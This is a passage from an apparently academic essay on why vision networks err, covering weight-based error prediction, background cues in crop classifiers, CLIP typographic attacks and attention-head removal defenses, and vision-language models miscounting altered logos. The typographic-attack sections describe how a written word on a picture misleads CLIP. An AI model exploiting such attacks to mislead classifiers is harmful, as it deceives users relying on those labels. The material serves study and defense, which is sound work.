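Researchers can also predict a network's errors from its weights, without running any pictures through it. The last layer has one list of weights for each class, and Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski (2025), in *Semantic Depth Matters*, treat each list as the network's template for that class. They measured how similar the templates were and compared the results with the classes that the network confused. They used eight designs, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, trained on photographs from 100 classes.

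They also looked up each pair of similar classes in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from the general ("entity") to the specific ("golden retriever"), and recorded the level of the most specific category that included both. This level averaged between 7 and 8 for the networks, the level of categories such as "animal" and "container". The higher a network's average, the more of its confusions were between classes with similar templates.

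Some of the links suggest where errors come from. One network had similar templates for coral reefs and for the rock beauty, a fish that lives on them, perhaps because the two are often photographed together. Another linked toucans with green mambas, possibly because of their green markings and habitats. Filus and colleagues guessed at these explanations after looking at a few photographs from each class.

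The prediction itself survives the sceptical reply, but arithmetic explains much of it. Each logit is a weighted sum of the final activations, so two classes with similar weights get similar logits. If every list of weights has length 1, the largest possible lead of one class over another is:

largest lead = length of the activations × √(2 − 2 × similarity)

A similarity of 1 means the templates are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles. If the activations have length 10 and the similarity is 0.98, the lead can be at most 2, which limits confidence between the two classes to 88%. If the similarity is 0.5, the lead can reach 10, which allows confidence of up to 99.995%.

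Similar templates therefore explain hesitant confusions better than confident ones. The measure counts both equally because it uses only the labels. The paper calls the similarity between templates "perceived similarity", which implies more than the weights show. Two templates can be similar because the animals look alike, their photographs have the same background, or both classes depend on a pattern that nobody has named.

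### Background features in photographs of crops

Networks can classify crops and weeds from parts of a photograph that contain little or no plant. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) builds on earlier work in which researchers trained networks on whole photographs and tested them on squares of 20 by 20 pixels. On one collection with nine classes of weeds, the networks were right 51% to 55% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Uneven class sizes explain only part of this difference.

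Dalal and colleagues looked for the features behind this ability. They used fixed formulas to measure properties of each square, such as its edges and textures. For each unit, a program then searched for a rule that separated squares that activated the unit strongly from those that activated it weakly. A rule might state that a certain texture value lies between 0.105 and 0.150. They tested each rule on squares that the program had not seen. A rule passed if squares that fitted it activated the unit significantly more than squares that didn't, and if the difference was large enough. In a random pair of one square that fitted and one that didn't, the one that fitted had to activate the unit more strongly at least about two times out of three.

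Of 48,013 pairs of a unit and a feature type, 27.4% passed. This method partly addresses the complaint that researchers invent feature names, because a formula defines each feature without reference to the network's label.

But the number of rules that passed did not follow the networks' dependence on context:

| Collection | Accuracy on squares, above guessing | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
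| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 points | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 points | 28.0% |

The number of units with a describable response was not enough to predict which networks relied on the background. The share that passed was also lowest in the deepest layers, averaging 12.0% compared with 40.2% in the middle layers. That difference is hard to interpret because a language model selected which features to test at each depth, and it selected edges, the most successful type, only for the middle layers.

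Dalal and colleagues studied units whose activations varied with the network's confidence. This correlation doesn't show that the units caused the confidence, and the researchers acknowledge that their associations don't establish which features influence the label. They propose testing for influence by changing the features and seeing whether the predictions change.

### A written word that changes the label

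Interventions have gone furthest with a different error, the typographic attack, in which a misleading word in a picture can change the label CLIP gives it. CLIP labels a picture by comparing it with captions, and it may label a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone writes "goose" across it. Gabriel Goh and colleagues described these attacks in 2021 and found units in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name.

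The versions of CLIP used in later experiments process images with a vision transformer. It divides the image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each patch, plus another list, the class token, for information about the whole image. To collect this information, each of the transformer's attention heads assigns weights to the patches and the class token, and adds a weighted mix of their activations to the class token. CLIP then compares the final class token with the captions.

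Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers at which information about a written word enters the class token. They added wrong words to photographs from 100 classes and trained simple decoders to identify either the object or the word from the class token after each layer. The object became gradually easier to decode, whereas the word was hard to decode in the first half of the network and then became much easier. By the last layer, the decoders identified the word more than 99% of the time in all the models tested.

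Hufe and colleagues then placed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. A few heads in the second half of the network stood out, and the word became easy to decode only after these heads. To choose which heads to remove, they started with the head that scored highest on this measure and worked down. They added a head to the set if removing it improved accuracy on the pictures with wrong words, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs had dropped by one percentage point. The final sets contained at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

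Removing the heads means setting their contributions to the class token to zero. In one model, this raised accuracy on pictures with wrong words from 46.7% to 68.8%, and in the other four sizes of model it raised accuracy by 16.7 to 21.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary photographs changed by less than one point, whereas general damage to the network would have reduced it. Removing the heads also raised accuracy on collections of pictures that were not used to choose them. On photographs of food with wrong words added, the gain was 20 to 29 points.

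Another experiment left the heads in place and varied their attention to the patches. The probability of the written label rose when this attention increased and fell when it decreased. This result is especially relevant to confident errors because it concerns the probabilities as well as the top label.

One head also responded to writing that was already in the photographs, so it was evidently not just responding to a quirk of the artificial text. Its attention to the patches was usually low on ordinary photographs, but those where it was much higher turned out to contain watermarks or copyright tags. By contrast, a decoder trained to detect the added text did so perfectly but missed the real writing in many ordinary photographs.

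### How much the interventions remove

*Dyslexify* needs labelled pictures to choose the heads, but Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) choose them without class labels in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. They break each head's output into many simpler components, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and look at which pictures activate each component. For some heads, these pictures show similar objects, while for others they share little except similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". One score measures how alike the pictures are, and another measures how strongly the patches with text support the component.

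The table gives CLIP's average accuracy, across five model sizes, at labelling objects in ordinary photographs and in three collections of photographs with misleading text.

| Method | Ordinary | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by picture similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
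| Heads chosen by text support | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |

The average loss on ordinary photographs is small, but the largest model loses 2.9 points. To reduce this loss, Liu and colleagues suppressed a head only when its output was unusually large compared with its output on pictures without text. This cut the largest model's loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the gains.

Even with the best intervention, the model still mislabels 29% of the pictures in RTA-100, although it would probably mislabel some of these without the text. The written word may also influence the label by routes other than the heads that researchers remove. Hufe and colleagues point out that many systems built on CLIP use the patches as well as the class token, so the word could still reach those systems through the patches.

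Choosing a set of heads doesn't require a theory of what they represent. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) defines the task as finding a small set of components whose removal gives the most protection with the least damage. It calls such a set a "typographic reading circuit", which describes what the components do in the attack, but the definition doesn't depend on that name.

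### Reading a word or seeing a goose

Strengthening or weakening a state can reverse a confident label, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that the class token for the cat with "goose" written on it has length 1, and that its components along two perpendicular caption directions are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.8 for "goose". These components are its similarities to the captions. CLIP multiplies similarities by a fixed number before applying the softmax. If that number is 20, "goose" leads by 4 and gets a probability of 98.2%.

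Now suppose an intervention halves the part that points towards "goose", from 0.8 to 0.4. After CLIP rescales the class token to length 1, the similarities are 0.83 for "cat" and 0.55 for "goose". "Cat" now leads by about 5.5 and gets 99.6% of the probability. The intervention corrects a confident error, and the calculation is the same whether the halved part represents a goose, the word "goose" or nothing at all.

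The experiments on real models therefore establish that these heads contribute to the error, but not that they misrepresent the cat. The heads might represent the letters, which really are on the picture. The grouping of "Tamron" with "Tabor" by their lettering fits this better than the idea that the heads represent geese, and Liu and colleagues describe the components as tuned to the shapes of text.

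The results for Defense-Prefix support the same reading. This method adds a learned element to the captions and leaves the processing of the picture unchanged, yet it raised accuracy on the Disentangling photographs from 45.6% to 67.8%. For the pictures it corrected, the class token was the same as when CLIP gave the wrong label, so the token contained enough information to favour the right label. The fault in those cases may lie in how CLIP compares pictures with captions, which would be misuse in Baker and colleagues' terms.

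The units that respond to both a thing and its name are better candidates for misrepresentation. If such a unit represents geese, it misrepresents a cat with "goose" written on it, but if it represents "a goose or the word 'goose'", its response is correct. This is the disjunction problem again, and switching the unit off would not resolve it, because the effect on the label would be the same in either case.

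A theory of function complicates the choice between them. CLIP learned by matching pictures with captions from the web, and a word written in a picture is often good evidence of what the caption mentions. Someone who posts a picture of a cat with "goose" written on it may well mention the word in the caption. If learning sets the standard, a unit that responds to the word may be doing what training shaped it to do, and it fails only by the standard of someone who uses CLIP to identify animals. Judging by learning and judging by design can therefore give different results for written words, although they gave the same result for the altered panda.

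### Miscounting familiar things

Other errors occur when something looks familiar but one detail is different. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave vision-language models altered pictures of well-known things, such as an Adidas-like logo with four stripes instead of three, and asked them to count. Average accuracy was 17.05% across seven kinds of pictures, including animals, logos and chess. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21.09 percentage points. Accuracy rose to about 40% as the models reasoned for longer, then fell with further reasoning.

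*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) directly compared accuracy on ordinary and altered pictures. Sixteen models, 14 of them open-weight, averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The two papers used different pictures and models, so the higher score in 2026 doesn't by itself show that models improved. The scores measure accuracy, not how much probability the models gave their answers.

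These errors are more predictable than most because most of the wrong answers were the usual number for the object. Anyone who knows that the genuine logo has three stripes can predict that a model may miscount the stripes on an altered version and that, if it does, it will probably answer "three". Because this prediction specifies the wrong answer in advance, it is not undermined by the objection that researchers choose the names of features.

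Alzahrani and colleagues found that the models' activations partly contain the evidence needed for the right count, and that models attend less to the parts they should count when they give the usual number. They conclude that the models favour prior knowledge over evidence they have encoded. These results suggest that the error is more complicated than the model representing the logo as having three stripes. The link with attention is a correlation, so low attention might cause the wrong answer, or the two might share a cause.

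In *Anchored, Not Graded*, Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap with pictures that contain no familiar object. They showed models two dotted surfaces meeting at an angle and asked how steeply the surfaces sloped. The models mostly gave a few fixed answers, such as 0° or 45°, whatever the picture. Yet in four models, simple decoders could extract information about the slope from the part of the model that processes images.

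Further training of one of these models reduced its average error from 48.3° to 4.7° and raised the number of different answers it gave from 3 to 171. Some answers still came up too often. The result supports the view that the model could have used information it usually ignored, although training may also have taught it new ways of processing that information. It doesn't support the view that the model's visual states had falsely represented a flat surface.

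Someone who denies that the model's internal states have content can explain the miscounted stripes by a correlation. In the training data, pictures of the logo appeared with text about three stripes, so the question prompts "three" more strongly than the visible stripes prompt "four". The claim that the model represents three stripes predicts the same wrong answer, so the model's count alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

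Vision-language models allow a fairer test because they can answer many questions about one picture. If an internal state represents the altered logo as having three stripes, the model's other answers should agree with that. The model should answer that the logo matches the genuine one, and it should outline only three stripes when asked to mark them all. If the question about the number merely triggers a familiar phrase, the model might answer "three" and still outline four.

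Researchers could then strengthen the state that carries the visible stripes. The answer should move to the correct number, whether four or five, and not just away from three. An explanation in terms of content would have a clear advantage if changing this one state corrected the count, the comparison with the genuine logo and the outlines, and if the correlations measured in training did not predict that these answers would change together. Neither the removal of heads from CLIP nor the counting experiments provide such a result.
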